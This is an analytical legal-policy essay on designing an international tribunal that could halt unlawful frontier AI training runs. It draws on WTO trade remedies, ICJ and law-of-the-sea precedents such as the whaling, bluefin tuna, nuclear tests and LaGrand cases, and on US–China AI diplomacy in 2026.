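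Trade lawyers increasingly doubt that anyone can separate trade from security. *From Promise to Precarity* (Durkee, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Harlan Cohen on "the final disintegration of any line between economy and security". If every state may restrict AI trade whenever it thinks its security requires it, a state need not wait for a tribunal, and it can also use safety as an excuse to protect its own companies. An AI treaty would have to make its members give up this freedom towards one another, at least until the tribunal had ruled.

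Members could agree not to challenge one another's AI restrictions at the WTO, but a country outside the treaty could still complain. Russia's pending challenge to the European Union's carbon border charge may indicate how such a complaint would go. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) reports that the WTO created a panel in September 2026 to hear the case. The charge depends on how much carbon a foreign factory emitted, much as an AI ban would depend on how a foreign company trained its model.

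### The test case under trade rules

Under the certification scheme, A would take its evidence to the International AI Organization. Ideally, C would resolve the matter before any trade penalty was imposed. Its licensing law would forbid the data centre from serving an unlicensed project, so its regulator could order the operator to stop, perhaps within days. C would then keep its certificate because its regulation had worked.

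If both regulators did nothing, the organization would have to decide whether B's and C's systems of regulation still met the standards, and a single missed run would not prove that they didn't. B might promise reforms and ask for a year to make them. Meanwhile, the company would finish the run on chips it already had, so an export ban would affect only its next model.

A tribunal with the WTO's procedure would be slower still. It would require 60 days of consultations, so the run would end 18 days before A could request a panel. In urgent WTO cases, such as those involving perishable goods, a complainant may request a panel after 20 days. A training run would surely qualify as urgent, but the panel would still take months to rule and could not order provisional measures.

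WTO remedies also apply only to future conduct. A losing government must bring its law into line, but it does not have to reverse what has already happened. B could comply by tightening its licensing rules after the run, and its company would keep the model. If B refused, A could impose almost no retaliation, because the WTO limits retaliation to the value of lost trade and A has probably lost none. An AI treaty would need another formula for retaliation, perhaps based on what the company expected to earn from the model.

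A better design would aim the penalty at the model itself. A small panel could decide within weeks whether the run was lawful. If it was unlawful, every member would keep the model out of its market until inspectors confirmed that the company had deleted it. The ruling would still come too late to stop the run, but investors might not fund a model they knew the company could not sell. This design would also spare B's other firms. However, the company could hide a copy or secretly use the model to improve a lawful one.

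### Who can be cut off

Trade penalties would work best against State C. It probably imports all its chips and rents out its data centres to foreigners, so losing its certificate could ruin the business. C would have good reason to switch off the power before the tribunal ruled against it.

The strength of the threat to B depends on what B makes. If B designs the world's best AI chips, as the United States does, refusing to sell it chips is a weak threat. An import ban would deprive other countries' companies of the best models while B's own companies kept using them. B could also retaliate by withholding chips from everyone who joined the ban. China could retaliate similarly by withholding rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. It restricted their export in 2025 during its tariff dispute with the United States.

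Trade retaliation by a small state can fail to make a large one comply. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005, and arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The United States kept the restrictions for years afterwards because that sum would barely affect its economy. A coalition would have more leverage than a single small state, but it would need to include most of the large markets and the main chip-making countries.

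Some critics expect even a large coalition to fail against China. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements but uses its power to prevent others from enforcing them. It concludes that AI regulation would mostly hold back the United States. This view is probably too pessimistic about trade penalties in general, but they are less effective against a country that already faces restrictions on the most advanced chips.

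Trade penalties can make a forbidden model unprofitable, so they should work best against companies that want to sell one. A government that wanted the model for military power might accept the lost sales, and the certification scheme would not cover its military projects.

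## Past cases in which international courts ordered programmes to stop

Since the 1970s, international courts have ordered governments to halt whale hunts, tuna fishing, atmospheric nuclear tests and the execution of a prisoner, but none has ruled on an AI training run. The accused governments usually denied that the courts had jurisdiction, and some produced scientific evidence that the activity was harmless. An AI tribunal would have to deal with both defences.

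### How judges decided whether whaling was science

The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. But the 1946 whaling convention lets a government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan began a research whaling programme in the Antarctic in the first season after the moratorium applied to Japan. In 2005 it began a larger programme, JARPA II, under which it planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Japan sold the meat to help pay for the research.

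Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice on 31 May 2010. Both countries had made general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. Japan argued that a reservation about disputed maritime boundaries in Australia's declaration excluded the case, but the court unanimously rejected this argument. In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), the court found by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's JARPA II whaling permits did not qualify for the research exception. An AI treaty might well contain a similar exception for safety research, so the court's reasoning matters for its design.

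The judges first considered whether JARPA II involved scientific research. Australia proposed four criteria: a clear question to answer, appropriate methods (with killing as a last resort), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The court declined to adopt them because they described well-conceived research, which the treaty does not require. It accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific without defining "scientific research".

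Japan lost because of the words "for purposes of". The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They did not ask whether the objectives were worthwhile, whether another design would be better or what officials privately wanted. The judges expected Japan to explain its choices because it had issued the permits. Japan first argued that the court could intervene only if a decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith, but near the end of the hearings Japan accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable.

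The number of whales was the main problem. One aim of JARPA II was to detect changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. Japan's research plan calculated how many whales this would take each year, depending on the size of the change and the length of the study. If 90% were pregnant at the start, the figures were:

| Yearly decline to detect | Whales a year in a 6-year study | Whales a year in a 12-year study |
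| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

Australia accepted the equation behind these figures. To detect a decline of 1.5%, a six-year study would require killing about 4,000 whales in total, and a 12-year study about 1,000. Japan chose six years for minke whales and 12 for the other two species, although it wanted to model how the three species compete. The judges said they could not decide which period was scientifically better, but they objected that Japan had not explained how the different periods were compatible, or how it had arrived at 850 whales from the widely varying numbers needed for different parts of the study.

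Other evidence supported the same conclusion. When a judge asked what Japan had done to find out whether it could use non-lethal methods, Japan cited a one-page summary of a debate about the previous programme and an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after JARPA II began. Japan's own expert, Lars Walløe, testified that its scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly and that funding seemed to have influenced those sizes. The fleet caught fewer minke whales than planned in all but one season and no humpbacks, yet Japan never revised the programme's objectives or methods. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, one based on seven whales and the other on two.

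This approach would suit an AI tribunal because judges can compare a plan with its stated purpose without being leading scientists. Suppose State B's company says its run is safety research. The judges could ask why the study needs 10²⁵ FLOP, whether anyone checked whether a smaller model would do, and what the company has published so far. They would not have to decide whether the research was important. The weakness is that a company with good lawyers could justify the same run with a much better plan than Japan's.

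### What Japan did next

The court ordered Japan to revoke its existing JARPA II permits and grant no more under that programme. Australia had also asked for an order against any future whaling that was not for research. The judges considered this order unnecessary because the convention already forbade such whaling. They said they expected Japan to take their reasoning into account when it considered new permits.

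Japan announced that it would comply, and it killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In late 2015 it started a new research programme there, NEWREP-A, which would kill 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. This was about 60% below the old target but well above the fleet's average catch of about 200 a year while the case was pending. An expert panel of the whaling commission had concluded that Japan's proposal did not show a need to kill whales.

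In October 2015, shortly before the fleet sailed, Japan amended its declaration to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea from the ICJ's jurisdiction, so Australia could no longer use the declarations to bring a second case. Japan then left the whaling convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It stopped whaling in the Antarctic at the same time, nine years after Australia sued. Low demand for whale meat and the cost of sending an ageing fleet so far south probably contributed at least as much to the end of Antarctic whaling as the judgment did.

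If an AI tribunal stopped only a named training run, the company could start a slightly smaller one under another name. The order should therefore require the company, for some years, to get approval before starting any run with a similar purpose or scale.

### Interim orders when the evidence is uncertain

The judges in the whaling case had almost four years to study the evidence. Judges considering a provisional order have weeks, and courts have issued such orders on rather little proof.

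Australia, Japan and New Zealand managed southern bluefin tuna under a 1993 treaty with national quotas. All three agreed that the stock was at its lowest recorded level. Japan wanted to know how well the stock could recover, so in 1998 and 1999 it ran an "experimental fishing" programme on top of its ordinary catch. Australia and New Zealand argued that this endangered the stock and broke the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which obliges states to cooperate in conserving fish that migrate over long distances.

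On 15 July 1999, Australia and New Zealand notified Japan that they were starting arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Setting up an arbitral tribunal takes months. In the meantime, the convention lets a permanent court in Hamburg, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, order provisional measures if the parties cannot agree on another court within two weeks. Australia and New Zealand applied to it on 30 July, as soon as the two weeks were over. Japan objected that the dispute was about science and not law. After hearing one expert and three days of argument, the judges found that it was also about law and issued their order on 27 August.

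In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea acknowledged that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. It still ordered limits on fishing because the stock was severely depleted and the parties should show "prudence and caution". Each country had to keep to its last agreed quota, which was 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. Experimental catches would count towards the quota unless the other two countries agreed otherwise. Each country also had to report on its compliance by 6 October.

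The convention allows such measures to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The second purpose is useful where nobody owns the thing at risk. An AI treaty could likewise allow interim orders to prevent serious harm to public safety, so that a state requesting one would not have to show a specific danger to itself.

Japan had told the judges that its 1999 experiment would end by 31 August, four days after the order. The order mattered more for the programmes Japan had planned for 2000 and 2001. Japan suspended its experimental fishing while the order was in force, but on 4 August 2000 the arbitrators decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction. The 1993 tuna treaty left the parties to agree on how to settle each dispute, and the arbitrators interpreted this as excluding compulsory procedures under the law-of-the-sea convention. They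 cancelled the order's provisional measures but warned the parties not to disregard its effects, and the three countries went back to negotiating.

An AI treaty could have the same problem if its parties had also signed trade or technology agreements with their own dispute clauses. Its drafters should state expressly that no other agreement removes a case from the tribunal's jurisdiction.

Quotas also work only if someone can measure the catch accurately. In 2006, reviews of tuna sales in Japan suggested that its fleet had for many years caught far more than it reported. Japan disputed the scale, but the tuna commission cut Japan's quota roughly in half. The judges in 1999 had therefore probably based their limits on catch figures that were badly wrong.

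The ICJ required even less proof when Australia sued France on 9 May 1973. France had tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in six of the previous seven years at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia, and was preparing to test more. France told the court in a letter that its acceptance of jurisdiction excluded matters of national defence, and it refused to appoint a representative or attend the hearings.

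The judges went ahead without France. According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), they can issue an interim order without being certain of their jurisdiction, as long as the treaties the applicant relies on appear at first sight to provide a basis for it. France had cited reports by Australia's own radiation advisers, who had found no risk to public health, but the court answered that the information before it did not rule out irreparable damage from fallout. By eight votes to six, it told France to avoid tests that deposited radioactive fallout on Australian territory. The court granted New Zealand a similar order on the same day and by the same vote in a parallel case, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France) (Interim Protection)* (1973).

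If the possibility of irreparable damage were enough to justify a halt, a tribunal could stop almost any very large training run. The drafters of an AI treaty may want that, but halts that are this easy to order should have a short time limit and provide compensation for false alarms.

### Why judges might still refuse

Courts have also refused to stop projects, usually because the danger was not imminent enough. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from starting up a new nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The judges saw no need to block the plant in the short time before an arbitral tribunal could take over the case, and instead ordered the two governments to exchange information.

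In 2006 Argentina asked the ICJ to halt construction of two pulp mills on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. The court refused by 14 votes to 1. It reasoned that building the mills did not pollute the river, that they would not open for some time, and that Uruguay would bear the risk of having to change or dismantle them if it lost the case.

B's lawyers would rely heavily on the pulp mills decision. They would say that training a model harms nobody, that the danger begins only when someone uses it, and that the company can delete it if the tribunal finds a breach. The last argument is the weakest because a model, unlike a mill, can easily be copied or stolen before the company deletes it. Still, a judge applying only the general rules on provisional measures might well accept B's case. The treaty should therefore state that completing a forbidden training run counts as irreparable damage.

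### Orders that governments ignored

France held more atmospheric tests in July and August 1973 and again from June to September 1974. Australia told the court that these tests were a clear and deliberate breach of its order. During 1974, French officials began to announce an end to atmospheric testing. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said at a press conference on 25 July that the current round would be the last, and the defence minister said in October that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

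Australia did not think these statements were firm enough, but the International Court of Justice (1974) decided that they were. It held that a public statement by a government can bind the state if the government intends it to, even if the statement is oral and no other state has accepted it. Since France now had a legal duty to stop the tests, the court found by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to decide, and it never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

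France kept this promise. It moved its tests underground and continued them until 1996. It is hard to know how much the court influenced this, because France was also under heavy diplomatic pressure and its foreign minister said that its technology now made underground testing possible. But the court's idea of a binding announcement could be useful for AI. If B's president publicly promised that no company in B would exceed the limit, a tribunal might be able to hold B to that promise before any treaty was in force.

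In the LaGrand case the court acted much faster and had even less effect. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a killing during a bank robbery in 1982. American officials had not told them of their right to contact the German consulate, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and planned to execute Walter on 3 March. Germany sued and asked for provisional measures on 2 March (Zagaris, 2001, *ICJ Finds Against U.S. in Consular Convention Case*). The judges ruled the next day without a hearing, telling the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution until they had decided the case.

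The US government forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without asking her to obey it, and told the US Supreme Court that such orders were not binding. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, and Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that day.

In *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the International Court of Justice ruled for the first time that its provisional measures are legally binding. The American government had argued that they were not, and lawyers had debated the question for decades. The court's statute lets it "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds more like advice than a command. The judges found the measures binding mainly because a final judgment would achieve little if a party could destroy the subject of the case before the court ruled.

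States had often ignored provisional orders from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) before its LaGrand ruling in 2001. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) mentions cases about British oil interests in Iran, fishing off Iceland, the American hostages in Tehran and the war in Bosnia. The LaGrand ruling established that the orders were binding, but it did not end disobedience. In July 2008 the court ordered the United States not to execute José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and Texas executed him three weeks later. President George W. Bush had tried to make the Texas courts comply with an earlier ICJ judgment in the same dispute, but the Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the judgment unless Congress passed a law allowing it.

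This is a serious problem for an AI tribunal because the government that received the order would not be operating the chips. The treaty should require every member to pass a law in advance making the tribunal's interim orders enforceable in its own courts. Otherwise B or C could truthfully say it wanted to comply but had no legal power to shut down the data centre.

### Why some states obeyed

Japan twice followed the terms of orders that France and the United States would probably have ignored. It gave up fairly little by stopping, because whaling and experimental fishing were small activities that it could resume later in another form. France considered its tests essential to its nuclear deterrent. In the American cases, obeying would have required the federal government to confront a state government over a convicted murderer. Obedience therefore seems to depend a good deal on how much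 a government stands to lose by obeying, although a handful of disputes is too few to prove this. A large training run that a government considers vital to its security would be more like the French tests than the tuna experiment.

France, the United States and Japan each later reduced the ICJ's power to hear similar cases against them. France withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in January 1974, while the nuclear case was still pending. The United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and in 2005 it withdrew from the protocol that had let Germany and Mexico sue it. Japan excluded disputes over marine resources from its acceptance in 2015. These steps were all lawful, and they suggest that an AI tribunal might get only one chance to rule against a powerful state.

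France's withdrawal did not remove the case already before the court. An AI treaty could go further by delaying the effect of any withdrawal by at least a year and keeping the tribunal's jurisdiction over runs that began before the withdrawal took effect. C could not then protect its data centre by leaving the treaty mid-run.

### When one of the parties is a company

All of these orders went to governments. In the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a mining company can also be a party. The company must have a member state sponsor it to get a contract with the International Seabed Authority. Either the company or the Authority can take a dispute over the contract to the chamber, and the sponsoring state receives notice and may take part. The chamber can order provisional measures, and every member state must enforce the chamber's decisions as it would those of its own highest court. This enforcement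 rule would have removed the legal obstacle in the Medellín case.

The chamber's first task was to give an advisory opinion, which is not binding but carries considerable weight. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but worried that it could not afford the bill if there was an accident. At its suggestion, the Authority's council asked the chamber in May 2010 what sponsoring states had to do and when they were liable. The judges answered unanimously on 1 February 2011.

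They explained that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence by passing suitable laws, supervising its company and enforcing the rules, but does not have to guarantee the company's good behaviour. A contract with the company is not enough. The duty becomes stricter as the activity becomes riskier, and it can change as scientists learn more. The state also has some duties of its own, such as taking precautions when the evidence of danger is incomplete but plausible, and making sure the company assesses the environmental impact.

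If the company causes damage, the state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. If the state met its duties and the company cannot pay, the victims may get nothing. The judges suggested that the Authority could set up a trust fund to fill this gap.

The judges also held that rich and poor states generally have the same duties. Otherwise, companies might set up in whichever countries had the weakest rules, creating what the judges called "sponsoring States of convenience". An AI treaty would need the same principle. Without it, a small country that hosted a large data centre could plead that it had no experts to supervise it.

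Sponsorship would work fairly well for AI. A company that wanted to train a model above a certain size would need a sponsoring state and a contract that gave the tribunal jurisdiction over the company. In the test case, State A or an inspectorate could then seek an order against the company as well as B. B would be liable if it had failed to supervise the company, even if nobody in its government knew about the training run.

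A company can avoid the law-of-the-sea convention's rules on seabed mining if a powerful state stays outside the convention. The United States has never joined it. In April 2025 The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of the firm that Nauru sponsors, applied through an American subsidiary for US permission to mine the international seabed. Companies could avoid an AI tribunal in the same way if any country with enough chips refused to join it.

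### Whether an order would come in time

| Case | From request to interim order | From start of case to final decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LaGrand | 1 day | 28 months |
| Southern bluefin tuna | 28 days | 13 months (no jurisdiction) |
| Nuclear tests | 44 days | 19 months (no ruling on legality) |
| Whaling in the Antarctic | Australia did not ask for one | 46 months |

State A complains when the run has 42 days left. At the speed of the nuclear case, an interim order would come two days after the run ended. At the speed of the tuna case, it would come two weeks before the end if A could apply at once. If A first had to wait about two weeks, as Australia and New Zealand did, it would come one day late. In every case, the final decision would come long after the run ended.

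The LaGrand order shows that judges can act within a day, though it helped that the date of the execution was public and nobody denied that it would happen. An AI tribunal could act nearly as fast on a monitored data centre, where the judges would have the inspectors' figures from the start. For a suspected hidden site, it could order a pause of perhaps ten days on a plausible complaint, send in inspectors, and hold a hearing before the pause ended. At least one judge would need to be on call at all times.

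### How far a training run resembles a fishery or a test site

Whaling, fishing and nuclear testing all took place in seasons or series, so an order that came too late for one could still prevent the next. Australia waited through four more whaling seasons before the court's order stopped the fifth. But a company can finish a dangerous model in a single training run. In this respect, the closest precedent is the LaGrand case, which concerned an execution, a single act that nobody could reverse.

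Nuclear tests and whaling were also easier to detect than forbidden AI training would be. France announced danger zones for ships and aircraft before its tests, Australia could measure the fallout on its own territory without French permission, and protesters followed the whaling fleet around the Antarctic. Forbidden training would be more like the unreported tuna catches, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. A tribunal would therefore depend far more on inspectors.

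Fallout drifted across a border by itself, whereas an AI model causes harm abroad only if people use it, someone steals it or it escapes control. This makes it harder to satisfy a court that requires proof of imminent damage. But the tribunal could still act after a training run had finished. No order can reverse a whale's death or a nuclear explosion, while a finished model may still be on the company's computers. The judges could order the company to disconnect it, let inspectors guard the files and forbid anyone to use or copy it until they had decided the case. This would be less safe than stopping the run, since a copy might already exist, but far better than ordering a halt two days after the run had ended.

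## Whether the major powers would accept binding rulings

The training runs an AI tribunal would most need to stop are likely to happen in the United States or China. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and each has defied a binding international ruling. In late 2026 both were willing to discuss the risks of AI, but neither had proposed a body that could rule against it.

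### Consent and the veto

States can accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance by making a general declaration, but fewer than half of the UN's members have done so. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has. The Marshall Islands relied on that declaration in 2014 to sue the UK over nuclear disarmament. The case failed. In 2017 the UK excluded such disputes unless the other four permanent members also consent to the court's jurisdiction, and it could exclude disputes over AI just as easily.

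A dispute clause in the AI treaty itself would be more reliable, but states can often join a treaty without accepting its dispute clause, as the United States and China did with the Genocide Convention. When Yugoslavia sued the United States under that convention in 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign, the International Court of Justice removed the case from its list within five weeks because of the US reservation to the clause. The drafters of an AI treaty could forbid such reservations, but a major power might then stay out.

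Winning a case may also achieve little. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the winner of an ICJ case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but any permanent member can veto enforcement, even one that lost the case. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement. The council has never used Article 94 to enforce a judgment.

The UN Security Council can bind states that never agreed to a court. In 1993 it created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia by resolution, and every UN member had to cooperate. In theory it could create an AI tribunal in the same way. But its permanent members would be very unlikely to approve one with power over their own companies, so any tribunal it created would probably have authority only over other countries.

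### The United States and Nicaragua

In early 1984 Nicaragua was preparing to sue the United States for mining its harbours and arming the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946 and had promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance. On 6 April 1984 it announced that, with immediate effect, its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued three days later. The court held the United States to the six months' notice, and the case went ahead.

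The United States challenged the court's jurisdiction and lost. In January 1985 it announced that it would take no further part in the case, and in October it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of that jurisdiction. On 27 June 1986 the judges found that the United States had violated the rules against using force and intervening in other states' affairs, and ruled that it must stop and pay compensation. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million in aid to the contras.

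Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. In October 1986, 11 of the 15 members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The United States never paid, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991. The notice period had kept the case before the court, as intended, but could not make the United States comply with the judgment.

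### China and the South China Sea

China accepted compulsory arbitration when it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. Ten years later it excluded some subjects, including sea boundaries and military activities, as the convention allows. The Philippines therefore avoided those subjects in its 2013 case and asked whether China could claim historic rights over most of the South China Sea, and whether certain rocks and reefs entitled their owner to wide zones of ocean.

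China refused to take part, though it published a paper arguing that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction. In July 2016, three and a half years after the case began, the five arbitrators unanimously decided nearly every point in favour of the Philippines. China called the award null and void. The award is legally binding, but the law-of-the-sea convention has no body that could enforce it, and China could veto any action by the Security Council.

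While the South China Sea arbitration was pending, China built large artificial islands on several of the disputed reefs. The arbitrators found that this had aggravated the dispute and permanently destroyed evidence of the reefs' natural condition, which they had to assess. An AI company that finished a training run during the proceedings and deleted the logs would leave a tribunal with the same problem.

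Great powers do sometimes accept binding decisions. Both countries in the two cases joined the WTO and changed laws after losing disputes there. They had a lot to gain from a system that also bound their trading partners, although the United States later disabled its appeals court. To accept an AI tribunal's rulings, a government would need to expect a similar benefit, mainly the assurance that its rivals were also stopping.

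### What governments wanted in late 2026

The American position left little room for a tribunal. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would now call AI "super intelligence" and would not stifle it. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he also said the technology had some bad elements and people had to be careful with it. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who found a dangerous project would have no legal power to stop it. The United States has also sanctioned the International Criminal Court, so its objection to international judges extends beyond AI.

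China is friendlier to international institutions for AI. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose one, a global AI cooperation organisation. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, proposes making it a treaty-based body with binding safety standards, compliance monitoring and dispute resolution. These powers are Huang's suggestions, not the Chinese government's position. Even Huang would limit the organisation to civilian AI and leave military systems to separate treaties, so it might have no jurisdiction over a company's training run if the company's government said the model was for defence.

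US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to a regular dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

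Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. A tribunal would have great difficulty applying a promise found only in one side's account of the talks.

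It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the exchange as forthcoming on 24 November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November.

Bessent expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed a more demanding agenda. It suggested that the countries define a major AI risk, settle which incidents each must report and how quickly, and decide what happens if one of them fails to report. The last item comes closest to a binding obligation, because someone would have to decide whether a country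 had failed to report. Neither government has publicly proposed giving that decision to a third party.

Outside experts did not expect the US-China talks to go much further. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. An AI tribunal would need such systems too, because a government cannot hand over information that its companies do not have to give it.

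A third position came from a group of countries that mostly lack frontier AI companies. On 21 September the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a statement that 20 countries and the European Union had endorsed. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among them, while the United States, China and India did not sign. According to the Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, the statement asks developers to test systems before release and admit independent evaluators, governments to build common safety standards, and UN members to explore a new international institution. The article's summary mentions no power to issue binding rulings. The article also warns that the UN's work on cyber security has produced only voluntary norms since it began in 2004.

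The strongest demands have come from individual legislators. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to promote an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* presents both bills, and a call for a ban by more than 70 British parliamentarians, as signs of political momentum. As Miotti describes them, the bills would have governments seek an international ban but do not specify who would rule on breaches. A domestic ban would still help a tribunal, because a national court could enforce it against a company without waiting for a treaty.

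### A joint commission

If the United States and China will not accept foreign judges, their own officials could examine alleged breaches together. The United States and the Soviet Union did this from 1972 in the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled questions about compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The commission met in private and could make decisions only when both sides agreed.

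Its hardest case concerned a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites found it under construction in 1983, and the radar's location violated the treaty. The Soviet government denied this for years, then admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Six years of argument was tolerable because the radar was still unfinished. A commission on AI would have to resolve a dispute within days, and in the test case, B could keep disagreeing until the run was over.

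However, a joint body can include judges even when the two governments are enemies. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal was part of the 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. Each country appoints three of its nine members, and the other three are neutral. Iran agreed to keep some of its previously frozen money in a special account, from which successful American claimants were paid. As long as Iran kept the account funded, it could not avoid paying these awards by ignoring them.

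The equivalent for AI might be a lock on the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions proposals for signatories to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that they could halt development by withholding a key. If the neutral members of a tribunal held one of the keys, their ruling could take effect without B's cooperation. But B and C would be giving foreigners the power to switch off some of their most valuable computers, a far greater concession than signing a dispute clause. Finke's own analysis assumes that no such system exists and that states would comply mainly out of concern for their reputation.

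### A coalition without the largest powers

The countries behind the Finnish statement could also create a tribunal for themselves. Many of them already accept the authority of the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2021 that court fined Poland €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order about the discipline of judges, and the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. An AI tribunal whose members shared a large common fund could enforce its interim orders in the same way.

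Such a tribunal could handle the test case if C had joined and B had not. The *Monetary Gold* rule would prevent the judges from deciding whether B had broken the law, but a treaty could make C responsible for any run on its territory, whatever B did. The ICJ allowed a similar claim in 1992, when it let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining even though Britain and New Zealand had shared in governing the island. The judges could then order C to cut the power. The company would probably do its next run in a country outside the coalition, and the tribunal could do nothing about runs in American or Chinese data centres.

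Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, thinks the UK could lead an effort to draw the major powers in. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he cites Britain's part in negotiating the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and land mines. That record is mixed, since the United States and China joined the first two treaties but never joined the land-mine treaty.

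Miotti, who is less interested in persuading the holdouts, wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and use the West's control over chips to prevent anyone else from building it. He says this does not require a global regulator, although he had proposed an enforcement agency in 2023. His coalition could act quickly, but it would be judging countries that had never accepted its authority, and China would see little difference between its findings and an American export control.

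Another way to win consent is to narrow the scope of binding rules. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes limiting them to loss of control over frontier systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply only to systems that took 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train and were also much more capable than earlier systems. Everything else would be left to voluntary cooperation or national law. Stauffacher models the proposal on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system.

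The comparison with international banking standards supports narrow rules more than binding ones. Those standards have no legal force until governments write them into their own law, and no court rules on a country that fails to do so. Stauffacher's threshold is at least a hundred times as high as the MIRI draft's threshold for banning training, so a treaty that the major powers could accept might permit the training runs that worry its supporters most.

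Stauffacher thinks most countries would reject even narrow limits unless the treaty also gave them access to AI, for example through open models and shared regional computing centres. Such access could well persuade a country like C, which needs foreign chips and expertise, but it offers the United States and China very little, since they already have both.

### Opinions that need no consent

The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion on any legal question. No state can veto the request, and the court can answer even if the government most affected objects. Harold Koh, formerly the State Department's chief lawyer, and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that warnings from heads of technology companies demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A request for an advisory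 opinion is one effort that could begin without American or Chinese support.

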